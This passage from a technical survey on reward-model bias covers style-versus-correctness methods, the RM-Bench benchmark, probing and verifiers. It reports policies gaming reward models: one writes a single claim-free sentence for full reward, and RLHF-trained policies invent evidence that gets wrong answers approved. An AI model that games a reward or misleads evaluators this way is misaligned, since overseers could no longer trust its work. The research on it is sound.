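The gain on the hardest chat questions is large, but accuracy on reasoning, which covers mathematics and code, fell by four points. Liu, Xiong and colleagues suggest that surface features matter less in these subjects, which could explain why accuracy did not improve, but not why it fell. A policy trained with RRM reached a length-corrected win rate of 52.5 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 48.3 per cent for the ODIN policy, but scored slightly lower on MT-Bench, with 8.31 against 8.39.

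Rearranged pairs also leave a reward model room to favour style. The model learns from them that style does not make up for irrelevance, but the original pairs remain in the data, and in those the more polished answer may still tend to win. A model could fit all the labels by checking relevance first and then favouring polish among the relevant answers. Liu, Xiong and colleagues tested for a simple version of this by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the winning answers in the training data. When RRM picked the best of several answers, it chose ones with the phrase less often than an ordinary reward model did, so the method helps with at least one conspicuous phrase.

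Pairing an answer with a rewritten version can keep a reward model from choosing by relevance alone, because both answers stay on topic. Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, used a language model to name the qualities that should matter for a prompt and to rewrite answers so that they became better or worse on one of them. They also added pairs labelled as ties, whose answers differ mainly in superficial ways. Developers don't have to list every style bias in advance, but they have to trust the language model's list of what matters.

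*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tests, on a small scale, training on rewrites that change only the substance. Two attorneys prepared good answers to questions on law, policy and compliance. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each answer to contain one fault, such as a fake authority or a missing step in the reasoning, while keeping its length and structure. Law students reviewed all 784 pairs, and the faulty answers were on average 1 per cent longer than the good ones.

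The researchers fine-tuned eight reward models on a fifth of these pairs, mixed with ordinary preference data. With five ordinary pairs for every rewritten one, the models' average accuracy rose from 62.3 to 69.6 per cent on their weakest types of fault and from 79.9 to 82.1 per cent on the other types. These averages are calculated from the published results for each model. The gains are modest, but the training set included only about 160 rewritten pairs.

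### Removing directions from a trained model

Rewritten pairs can also show where a reward model represents a style feature, so developers can remove the feature without retraining. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four recent reward models and an older one based on DeBERTa.

To find a direction for length, they had a language model expand correct answers to school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477. They took the list of numbers that the reward model computes for the last token of each answer, averaged these lists for the long and the short versions, and subtracted one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction *p*. They then removed it from the list *h* for any new answer:

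$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

Suppose the list had only two numbers and the second one tracked length. With *h* = (3, 2) and head weights of (1, 0.5), the score is 4. Setting α to 1 removes the second number and leaves a score of 3.

This worked well for length. The rank correlation between the DeBERTa model's scores and length on RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench, fell from 0.61 to 0.07. When the five models each picked the best of 64 solutions to mathematics problems, their average accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent.

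Removing directions also reduced two other biases. Before the edit, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", and the edit reduced this drop. It also reduced the effect of answer order in some models, including three of the five on multiple-choice questions.

The edits reduced general accuracy slightly. The average score on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent after the edit for length, and was also 69.3 per cent after the edits for all three biases together. Fein and colleagues report that the loss is statistically within an acceptable margin, but they set that margin at five points, about the spread among the top five models on the benchmark.

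Some biases persisted. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured it in 24 to 63 per cent of cases, even though they had scored the correct answer highest without the suggestion. Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce this bias without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. The models' scores also correlated with how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Fein and colleagues argue that no single direction can remove this bias, because it is mixed with the content of the answers.

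HARVE edits the reward head instead of the list of numbers:

$$w' = w - \alpha P w$$

Here *w* is the head's list of weights, and multiplying by *P* keeps only the part of *w* that lies along the chosen directions. For a linear head, this produces the same scores as removing those directions from *h*. The important differences are in how researchers choose the directions and the strength α.

Liu, Bo and colleagues took pairs in which the reward model had scored the faulty answer higher, and averaged the change from the good answer to the faulty one. Setting α to 1 removes the faulty answers' average lead in those pairs, and setting it higher reverses that lead. They selected values from 1.10 to 2.50, so HARVE penalises the features that had raised the faulty answers' scores rather than just ignoring them.

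| Average accuracy of eight reward models | Original | Fine-tuned on rewrites | HARVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of fault chosen for editing | 62.3% | 69.6% | 86.2% |
| Other types of fault | 79.9% | 82.1% | 80.9% |
| RM-Bench pairs where the wrong answer is more elaborate | 56.4% | 57.0% | 61.7% |

These averages again come from the per-model results. The paper's text gives smaller gains for HARVE than its table does, 21.1 points instead of 24.0 for the chosen faults and 2.4 instead of 5.3 for RM-Bench. The text also reports improved accuracy on the other faults for all eight models, but the table shows a drop for three. RM-Mistral gained over 20 points on RM-Bench, almost half of the eight models' total improvement. The researchers also considered RM-Bench scores when choosing α, so RM-Bench is not an independent test.

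HARVE did not improve results on the pairs most relevant to style, in which polished writing hides a flaw. Accuracy on these pairs fell in four of the eight models, and the average dropped by about one point. The researchers also estimated a general style direction by comparing the longest quarter of good answers with the shortest quarter. Removing only this direction lowered accuracy on the chosen faults by an average of 0.8 points, while removing the full directions raised it by 16.7 points. Most of HARVE's benefit therefore does not come from removing a general preference for longer or more elaborate answers.

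### Reweighting the training data

Another approach leaves the network's design alone and changes how much each training pair counts. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, first trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on about 75,000 pairs. They then sampled many slightly altered versions of it that still fitted the data well. If the versions that did better on a particular training pair also did better on a group of test pairs, giving more weight to that training pair should improve results on the group. They express this relationship as a covariance:

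$$\chi_j(\phi) = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi,\; \ell_j - L\big]$$

In this formula, φ is the loss on the group of test pairs, ℓ_j is the loss on training pair *j*, and *L* is the average training loss. A negative value means that more weight on the pair should reduce the test loss. The researchers set a target *dμ* for how the test losses should change and calculated a weight for each pair:

$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,(\chi^{\dagger} d\mu)_j$$

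The researchers used a pseudo-inverse, χ†, to calculate the weight of each pair from the desired changes in test losses. These losses came from RM-Bench, which varies the style of correct and wrong answers. The simpler of two targets was to lower the loss when the wrong answer is more elaborate and raise it when the correct answer is. The calculated weight was negative for 5.3 per cent of the pairs, so the researchers swapped the winning and losing answers in those pairs. The more detailed target set separate goals for chat, code, mathematics and two kinds of safety question.

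| Accuracy | Original | Simple target | Detailed target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer more elaborate | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| Same style | 70.6% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
| Wrong answer more elaborate | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% |

Reweighting made the reward model much less dependent on style, but hardly any better at recognising correct answers. With the simple target, accuracy rose by 14.2 points when style favoured the wrong answer and fell by 14.0 when it favoured the correct one. When both answers had the same style, accuracy fell by 1.5 points. SteerRM, which suppresses a reward model's internal features for Markdown formatting, shows a similar pattern in the results that Wang, Donoway and Murfet quote. In its best main result, accuracy rose by 10.3 points when style favoured the wrong answer, fell by 5.5 when it favoured the correct one, and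 barely changed when styles matched.

The researchers used RM-Bench both to choose the targets and to measure the results, so these gains are weaker evidence than gains on an unseen test would be. They also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the targets. The method requires a lot of computation, with about 2,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor needed to calculate the weights for the 9B model. The same weights produced similar gains in Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, but a gain of only 2.8 points in a Llama model.

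Length can carry useful information. For example, some safety questions sound dangerous but deserve a proper answer, and for these the correct response is usually long while the wrong one is a short refusal. The simple target cut accuracy on these questions from 96.3 to 52.2 per cent when the correct response was more elaborate than the wrong one, and from 92.2 to 75.4 per cent when the two matched in style.

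Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced much of the damage to 2,112 training pairs in which a short refusal had lost to an answer at least twice as long. Reweighting had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27 and reversed the labels of more than a quarter of them. Restoring the pairs' weights to 1 recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy and preserved the gain on pairs with an elaborate wrong answer. The detailed target avoided most of the damage without this repair, but it lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 4.3 points.

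### Overcorrection and substitution

Developers can overcorrect when they remove style from the score. Fein and colleagues found that several recent reward models trained on data curated to avoid a preference for length could penalise length instead. These models recognised the same correct solution to a mathematics problem more often when it was short than when it was long, so padding a correct answer could make it score lower than a wrong one.

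A simple correlation between score and length would not reveal this problem. Skywork-Llama-8B is one of the models that penalize long correct answers, but its scores on RewardBench 2 had a positive rank correlation of 0.27 with length. Treating that correlation as bias and reducing it to zero could easily make the penalty worse. The length direction, which came from versions of the same answer, instead raised the correlation to 0.31.

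Removing a model's preference for confidence can also discard useful information. Fein and colleagues attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and checked whether reward models favoured high confidence when they had identified the correct answer. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the same edit lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13, though an edit at half strength did not lower it. The right amount to remove therefore differs between models, and developers need answers with known correctness to find it.

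Even a correction that works on existing answers can fail once a policy trains on the corrected reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes how removing one bias can push a policy towards another that is correlated with it. In the paper's experiment, a length penalty shortened a policy's answers as intended, but also made the policy overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. This substitution is worrying because people easily notice a long answer, but Hosking and colleagues found that a confident tone made crowdworkers less likely to notice factual errors.

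Lamparth and colleagues also prove that tests on a fixed set of answers cannot always distinguish a successful correction from an overcorrection or a substitution. All three can produce the same accuracy and win rates, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. The difference may appear only in answers that the policy starts to write after training, so developers need to check those answers for correctness as well as length.

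## Testing whether trained reward models tell correctness from style

A fair test of a reward model needs answers whose correctness and style vary independently, and ordinary preference benchmarks rarely provide them. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) correctly predicted 55 to 67 per cent of the labels in five public datasets from the answers' surface form alone. On RewardBench, always choosing the shorter answer is correct for 59.7 per cent of pairs, so a reward model can raise its score just by favouring brevity. RM-Bench, the source of the Schrödinger's cat example, avoids this by presenting every correct and wrong answer in the same three styles.

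### How RM-Bench works

Liu and colleagues took prompts from existing tests and produced a correct and a wrong answer to each. The method depended on the subject:

- **Chat:** GPT-4o wrote a correct answer. A prompt with 23 worked examples then led it to insert a factual error, and people checked both versions. One of the worked examples gives the human knee three cruciate ligaments instead of two.
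- **Mathematics and code:** GPT-4o answered each prompt several times, and the researchers used known solutions or unit tests to pick one correct and one wrong answer.
- **Safety:** For harmful requests, the correct response is a refusal. For harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, it is a proper answer.

GPT-4o's answers were usually long and formatted with Markdown. The researchers had it remove the formatting to make a plain detailed version, and then summarise that to make a concise one. Three correct and three wrong versions give nine comparisons per prompt:

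| Correct answer | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed, with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed, with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A reward model passes a comparison if it scores the correct answer higher. Style favours the correct answer in the Easy comparisons and the wrong answer in the Hard ones. The overall score averages all nine comparisons and gives the four subjects equal weight.

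A scorer that ignored content and always chose the more elaborate answer would get 100 per cent on Easy and 0 on Hard, and one that always chose the plainer answer would get the reverse. Both would average about 50 per cent, the same as guessing. A high Hard accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without the Easy accuracy. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, for example, scored 69.4 per cent on Hard but only 57.5 on Easy, so it probably penalizes elaborate answers.

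Removing Markdown shortened the average correct answer from 720 to 500 tokens in mathematics and from 385 to 172 in safety, which suggests that the rewrites also removed some content. In one published example, the Markdown version of a refusal includes advice about passwords that the plain version lacks. In chat, the detailed wrong answers are about 16 per cent longer than the correct ones, so a reward model that favours length would lean slightly towards the wrong answer even in the Normal comparisons.

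### Results from 2024

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024, so their results are now dated. Two of the leading models were Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which scores five attributes, and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which gives a single score. The safety figures below are averages of the published results for the two kinds of safety prompt.

| Accuracy (%) | Nemotron Easy | Nemotron Normal | Nemotron Hard | Skywork Easy | Skywork Normal | Skywork Hard |
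|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 86.2 | 75.4 | 52.1 | 94.7 | 80.0 | 33.9 |
| Mathematics | 76.2 | 60.2 | 43.0 | 87.6 | 65.9 | 28.4 |
| Code | 69.0 | 60.5 | 48.5 | 75.9 | 56.9 | 30.7 |
| Safety | 92.5 | 89.3 | 80.9 | 97.7 | 96.1 | 93.4 |
| All subjects | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |

When styles matched, Skywork picked the correct answer slightly more often than Nemotron, but style affected Skywork's scores much more. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a rough estimate of these effects if the overall percentages are treated as win probabilities. By this estimate, being correct raised Nemotron's score by about 0.9 points and a more elaborate style raised it by about 0.6. Each raised Skywork's score by about 1.1 points.

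Nemotron's Hard accuracy of 56.1 per cent is above chance only because of the safety prompts, where a refusal and a real answer are easy to tell apart. Its Hard accuracy averages 47.9 per cent over the other three subjects, compared with 31.0 per cent for Skywork.

Nemotron's smaller loss may not be due to its attribute labels, because it also has more than 40 times as many parameters as Skywork and learned from different data. Other results from the same benchmark show how much data can matter. Four single-score reward models started from the same 13-billion-parameter network and learned from 60,000 pairs each, but from different datasets. Their Hard accuracy ranged from 15.5 per cent with pairs from Chatbot Arena to 49.7 per cent with pairs from HH-RLHF, a spread of 34 points, compared with a gap of 9.5 points between Nemotron and Skywork. Size had a smaller effect. In two comparisons of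 13- and 70-billion-parameter models trained on the same data, the larger model scored about five points higher on Hard.

A comparison between models of the same size gives a similar result. URM-LLaMa-3-8B, which predicts five attributes, scored 80.2, 69.9 and 51.5 per cent on Easy, Normal and Hard. FsfairX, which predicts a single score and is also built on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, scored 86.5, 71.3 and 43.3. But URM gives verbosity a negative weight, which by itself would lower its scores for elaborate answers, however well its correctness head works.

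Attribute scores also don't guarantee a good result. NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter SteerLM reward model scored 52.5 per cent overall on RM-Bench, barely better than guessing, although a later comparison lists its RewardBench score as 88.8.

Liu and colleagues tested whether accuracy on RM-Bench predicts policy performance, using the four 13-billion-parameter reward models and the policies trained on them. Across mathematics, code and safety tasks, the correlation between reward model accuracy and policy performance was 0.55 for RM-Bench, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. With so few reward models, the RM-Bench correlation could be due to chance (p = 0.07), although Liu and colleagues call the relationship strong.

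### Nemotron's correctness and verbosity scores

Overall accuracy doesn't show whether the correctness score itself is at fault. Liu and colleagues therefore plotted Nemotron's correctness scores against its verbosity scores for concise and detailed answers without Markdown. If the two scores measured different things, the points would form four separate groups, because correct answers would score higher on correctness in both styles, and detailed answers would score higher on verbosity whether they were right or wrong.

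Nemotron's correctness scores clearly separated correct answers from wrong ones only for safety prompts. In mathematics and code, the scores for correct and wrong answers overlapped heavily. Liu and colleagues conclude that Nemotron has difficulty separating correctness from other factors in these subjects.

This overlap could occur because the correctness output detects errors but also rewards style, or because it does not detect the errors at all. The invented scores below show the difference.

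| Correctness score | Correct, concise | Wrong, concise | Correct, detailed | Wrong, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output misled by style | 2.8 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Output that cannot detect the error | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The misled output subtracts half a point for the error in either style but adds 0.8 for detail, so the detailed wrong answer scores higher than the concise correct one. Removing the bonus for detail would solve the problem. The other output has no style bias, so methods for removing style from the score would not fix it. It needs a more capable network or information from outside the answer.

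Normal accuracy helps to tell these faults apart, because an output that was only misled by style would get every Normal comparison right, while one that could not find errors would have to guess. Nemotron's Normal accuracy was about 60 per cent in both mathematics and code, so its poor results there were probably largely due to failing to find the errors. Style lowered its accuracy further, especially in mathematics. In chat, it recognised 75.4 per cent of correct answers when styles matched but only 52.1 per cent when style favoured the wrong answer, so style caused more of its mistakes there. However, these percentages reflect Nemotron's overall verdicts, not its correctness output alone. Liu and colleagues say that they compare the scores of multi-attribute models element by element, but they do not say how they combine five comparisons into one verdict.

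The overlap in the plot may also exaggerate the problem. Suppose correctness scores vary by a point from one prompt to another, but the correct answer always scores 0.2 higher than the wrong answer to the same prompt. The scores for correct and wrong answers would overlap almost completely, even though they ranked every pair correctly. A better test would compare the correctness scores within each pair, with style held fixed.

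### Results from 2025 and 2026

Many newer reward models write an assessment before they choose an answer. In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one that lists the differences between two answers and marks each as material or immaterial. Differences in length and formatting count as immaterial unless the prompt specifies them. The model then turns the material differences into criteria, judges both answers by them and picks a winner. This method is meant to separate style from substance within each comparison, without a fixed set of attribute heads.

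The table compares its RM-Bench accuracy with that of other models.

| Accuracy (%) | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 69.5 |
| ArmoRM (19 attributes) | 67.8 | 57.5 | 53.1 | 92.4 | 67.7 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 67.2 | 67.5 | 63.6 | 91.7 | 72.5 |
| RM-R1, 7B DeepSeek version | 64.0 | 83.9 | 56.2 | 85.3 | 72.4 |
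| JudgeLRM, 8B | 54.2 | 86.4 | 65.5 | 91.3 | 74.4 |
| RightDiff, 8B | 73.1 | 75.9 | 63.2 | 92.4 | 76.1 |

RightDiff's 76.1 per cent is the highest overall score in Chen and colleagues' comparison, but it may not be the highest on the benchmark. They left out Skywork-Reward-V2, a newer series of reward models, although they cite the paper that introduced it. The commercial judges in the comparison, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024. SOLAR had already reached 78.6 per cent on chat in 2024, above RightDiff's 73.1.

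The largest gains since 2024 are in mathematics, where JudgeLRM and RM-R1 both passed 80 per cent. Both write out their reasoning before judging, which should help with errors that are found by working through the problem. But JudgeLRM's 54.2 per cent on chat is little better than guessing, so the ability to check a calculation doesn't carry over to factual errors in ordinary prose. Chen and colleagues report accuracy by subject but not by Easy, Normal and Hard, so it isn't clear how much of RightDiff's lead comes from ignoring style and how much from finding errors.

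A variant of RightDiff shows why both benchmarks are worth running. Continued training with a reward only for correct verdicts raised its RewardBench accuracy from 84.2 to 85.4 per cent but lowered its RM-Bench accuracy from 73.5 to 71.8 per cent. The model gave correct verdicts for the wrong reasons more often, as the share without matching evidence rose from 11.5 to 21.6 per cent. Also rewarding it for identifying the right differences reduced that share to 5.1 per cent.

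Small differences between papers' results may come from how they weight safety prompts. The 2024 results weight the two kinds of safety prompt equally, while the official scoring code, as Wang, Donoway and Murfet describe it, weights them by number of examples. This would raise Nemotron's overall score by about 0.7 points.

RM-Bench also varies only length and Markdown, so a good score is not evidence that a confident tone has no effect on a reward model's judgments. Liu and colleagues found a reward model that strongly favoured code without any explanation, a bias the benchmark does not cover. *BiasReducer* (2026) therefore uses RM-Bench's Hard comparisons alongside JudgeBiasBench, which tests for seven biases, including assertiveness, sentiment and appeals to authority.

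### Probing the network for each attribute

A reward model may compute information that its final score doesn't reflect, and probing looks for that information directly. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) kept each reward model fixed and trained simple classifiers, each predicting one attribute from the list of numbers that the model computes for the last token of an answer. The labels for correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity and helpfulness came from HelpSteer.

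In a version of the test with three levels per attribute, the classifiers for GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B predicted the right level of correctness for 51.5 per cent of answers and the right level of verbosity for 63.0 per cent. A baseline built on the same Llama model reached 46.5 and 61.9 per cent. GPM's network seems to hold somewhat more information about correctness than the baseline, but the difference for verbosity is too small to mean much with 1,038 test answers.

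These figures do not show that verbosity is easier to detect than correctness, because the labels may be distributed differently. In a simpler two-level version, five reward models of different sizes and designs all have exactly 90.9 per cent accuracy for complexity. That would happen if about 91 per cent of the answers had the same label and the classifiers always chose it.

The labels also come from the original HelpSteer raters, so a classifier can score well by predicting their mistakes. Even if the reward model's activations do encode correctness, probing doesn't show that the model uses this information, because the output layer may give it almost no weight.

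Huo and colleagues found that each probing score had a correlation above 0.8 with how well trained policies did on the matching quality. But they made their ten reward models by training two base models on five amounts of data, from 50,000 to 400,000 pairs. If more data raised all the scores together, each score could correlate with better policies even if the attribute it measures had no separate effect.

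### Rewriting answers to measure the effect of style

Controlled rewrites can show what a reward model uses, but a rewrite meant only to lengthen an answer may also fix typos, change the tone or make the text sound more like a language model. The reward model may respond to any of these changes.

*RATE* (2024) addresses this by rewriting the answer twice. If the original is short, a language model first makes it longer and then makes the longer version short again. The estimate compares the two rewrites:

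$$\text{effect of length} = r(x, y_{\text{long}}) - r(x, y_{\text{long}\to\text{short}})$$

Suppose a short answer with typos scores 1.0, the long rewrite scores 2.0 and the shortened rewrite scores 1.7. A single rewrite would suggest that length is worth 1.0 points. But 0.7 of that remains when the answer is short again, so it must come from other changes, and the estimated effect of length is only 0.3. (These numbers are invented.)

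In tests of length, sentiment, complexity and helpfulness, single and double rewrites gave significantly different estimates. The method cancels only changes that both rewrites share. If the language model invents a fact to lengthen an answer and removes it when shortening the answer, the estimate will mix the effect of length with that of the invented fact.

The same comparison could test each head of an attribute model. A longer rewrite with the same content should raise the verbosity score but leave the correctness score unchanged.

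### Testing for the right response as well as stability

A correctness score may stay the same under every rewrite and still be useless, as it would be if the scorer gave every answer a 3. Chen and colleagues therefore measure both an LLM judge's invariance, which is the probability that its verdict stays the same after an edit that should not affect it, and its sensitivity, which is the probability that its verdict changes after an edit that should change it. A scorer that always gives a 3 has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.

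Researchers tested how well seven judges could tell whether scientific claims go further than their evidence. Human annotators decided which edits changed the right verdict. The researchers then set cut-offs on the judges' graded scores so that each had an invariance of at least 0.90, meaning it rarely changed its verdict when the right verdict stayed the same. With these cut-offs, invariance averaged 0.945 and sensitivity averaged 0.319, so the judges missed about two-thirds of the edits that should have changed their verdicts. A looser cut-off would raise sensitivity but also cause more false alarms.

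The judges were more sensitive to exaggerations that widened a claim than to those that strengthened it. For example, if a study found that a method may improve performance in one river basin, an edit can widen the claim to all basins, or strengthen it by saying that the method "substantially and consistently" improves performance in that basin. Sensitivity was 0.121 higher for wider claims, and the difference was in the same direction for all seven judges.

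Tone is harder to separate from correctness when rewording makes a claim more confident. The added confidence is a matter of style if it leaves the claim unchanged, but it makes the claim wrong if the evidence supports only a cautious one. A correctness score should therefore stay the same after some edits to the wording and change after others that look very similar.

The study covers LLM judges and one kind of scientific error, so its figures are weak evidence about trained reward models. The two measures are easy to apply to reward models, though. The reward model in the cat example failed on both, since its score barely changed when the concept was wrong but rose when an empty closing clause was added.

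### Rephrasing answers after training

All these tests use answers that exist before a policy trains on the reward. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) also examines what happens after that training. It studies process reward models, which score the steps of a mathematical solution instead of the whole answer.

Before training, style seemed to have little effect on the scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, rephrasing a solution lowered its score by an average of only 0.02 for a seven-billion-parameter scorer from Skywork and 0.01 for one from Qwen. Inserting a false assumption lowered the Qwen score by an average of 0.78 but the Skywork score by only 0.15.

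The researchers then trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition. The only reward came from a smaller Skywork scorer with 1.5 billion parameters. During training, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but the policy never solved more than 3 to 4 per cent of the problems.

To see how much of the gain came from style, researchers had the trained policy solve AIME 2025 problems, then rephrased its solutions without changing the mathematics.

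| Solutions to AIME 2025 problems | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after training | 0.641 |
| Policy after training, solutions rephrased | 0.472 |

Training had raised the reward by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 (43 per cent) of that gain. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the removed part to wording that happened to score higher.

The remaining 57 per cent persisted after rephrasing, but this doesn't show that the mathematics improved. The paper describes the policy's solutions as elaborate but flawed, and the policy's accuracy on the training problems had barely changed. A policy can therefore exploit a scorer through an answer's content as well as its style, by writing arguments whose errors the scorer cannot detect.

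The 43 per cent is only a rough estimate. Tiwari and colleagues did not report rewards for rephrased solutions from the untrained policy, so some of the drop may come from rephrasing itself. They also used the 1.5-billion-parameter scorer in this experiment but tested the larger one for style beforehand, so the smaller scorer may have been sensitive to style from the start. It was easier to manipulate in another test, where adding 100 specially chosen tokens to flawed solutions raised its average score from 0.305 to 0.924, compared with 0.320 to 0.377 for the larger scorer.

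A reward model that scores whole answers for factual correctness may behave quite differently, so the percentage should not be applied to attribute heads. Developers can still use the procedure by rephrasing a trained policy's answers and checking whether the correctness head gives them the same scores. They also need to check the facts independently, since a stable score may only mean that the head keeps missing the same errors.

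Training on the Qwen scorer failed in another way. This scorer checks for wrong steps, and a solution's reward is the score of its worst step. The policy learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mathematical claims and therefore no mistakes, so it received a reward of 1.0 with an accuracy of zero. A correctness head that penalised only false statements could lead to the same behaviour. HelpSteer's definition of correctness would partly protect against this because it also requires a complete answer.

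## Taking correctness from sources other than ratings

A correctness score learned from ratings predicts what raters would say, including where they would be wrong. Suppose an answer with an invented citation deserves 1 out of 4 for correctness, but 80 per cent of raters miss the invention and give it a 4. If the rest give it a 1, the average rating is 3.4. For a model trained on squared error, 3.4 is then the best prediction for answers of this kind, and more ratings from similar people only bring the model closer to it. An obvious mistake that every rater catches gets a 1. Compared with a perfect 4, the subtle error lowers the policy's score by 0.6 points and the obvious one lowers it by 3, so training does much more to remove errors that people would have caught anyway.

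### When people approve wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when a policy trains on a reward that imitates human judgement. (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They chose tasks with known answers so they could compare human approval with correctness. In one task, a policy built on Llama 2 7B chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, a coding model wrote short programs. Evaluators could see the passage and had three minutes to judge each argument. They had ten minutes for each program.

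| Task and training reward | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training | Change in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on ratings of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

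Correctness barely improved in any of the three setups. After training, the policy's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used invented evidence that evaluators found more convincing.

Wen and colleagues based the programming reward on how evaluators check code. People in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward was for passing the two simplest of the benchmark's tests, which number about 34 per problem. This reward correlated more strongly with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) than passing every test did (0.49). One program from the trained policy passed every test that an evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's tests.

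A later replication casts doubt on the question-answering results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original code and found that the reward models never received the passage. They could score only how plausible an argument sounded. The policy received only a short extract during training, and by GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88 per cent of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question, so the policy could do little except guess. When the replicators ran the original setup, the policy learned to choose the same answer letter about 98 per cent of the time.

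They then supplied the full passages, switched to Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. Training with the reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes now raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. When they removed the full passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance.

Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three setups and did not use human evaluators, so they can't say how convincing the remaining wrong answers were. They also found that the original code had cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they did not rerun that experiment. The original study remains good evidence that people in a hurry approve well-argued wrong answers, but it is much weaker evidence that ordinary training produces a policy that writes them. The replication also suggests that a reward model trained on votes can reward correct answers if it has the source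 material to check them against.

### What each check can settle

Developers can take correctness from several other sources.

| Source | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Whether code gives the right output for the tested inputs | Other inputs, and whether people can read the code |
| Known solution or reference answer | Whether a short final answer matches | Whether the reasoning is sound |
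| Retrieved documents | Whether sources support each claim | Whether the claims are relevant or complete |
| Expert-written rubric | Whether an answer meets the listed requirements | Anything the experts did not list |

Unit tests and known solutions are the most reliable checks on correctness, but they cover few subjects, and training on them may not improve correctness in others. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with similar models that do not write out their reasoning. On six tests of long factual answers, the reasoning models' hallucination rates were on average 10 and 13 percentage points higher. The researchers suspect this is because reasoning training concentrates on mathematics and code, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

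A reference answer works best for questions with one short answer. Even then, a policy can reach the correct answer through a false reasoning step, so *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) adds the average factuality of the steps to the reward for a correct final answer. For longer answers, *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prepares a checklist of facts for each question before training and combines it with a preference model for readability, a format reward and a length penalty.

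Fact-checking against retrieved documents can cover many more questions. VeriScore, the method Chen and colleagues used, has a language model break an answer into claims, searches Google for evidence on each one, and has a language model decide whether the evidence supports the claim. The original program took about two minutes per answer, which is too slow for training that scores many thousands of answers. Chen and colleagues reduced this to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel. The verdict depends on what the search finds and how well the language model reads it, so this kind of verifier makes more mistakes than a unit test.

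Rubrics have a similar weakness, because someone has to decide whether an answer meets each requirement. Rao and Callison-Burch had three LLM judges apply yes-or-no checklists, one item at a time. The judges' verdicts matched human labels 76 to 79 per cent of the time for chemistry answers and 70 to 80 per cent of the time for chatbots' replies to health questions. Adding a second judge may not help much, since different judges tend to make the same mistakes. When the researchers used a classifier that was cheap to run and passed its uncertain verdicts to an LLM judge, accuracy rose by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge on any of their nine datasets, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight.

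### Rules for combining correctness with style

Rewarding correctness alone is not enough, because users also need to understand the answer. Wen and colleagues also trained policies with true correctness as the reward. These policies became more correct and misled evaluators much less than policies trained on a reward that imitated human approval. But on the question-answering task, the reward depended only on choosing the right answer, so the explanations remained unconvincing and evaluators often marked themselves as unsure.

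The simplest combination is a weighted sum, like the one NVIDIA used for HelpSteer2. Let *c* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let *s* be a style score from 0 to 4:

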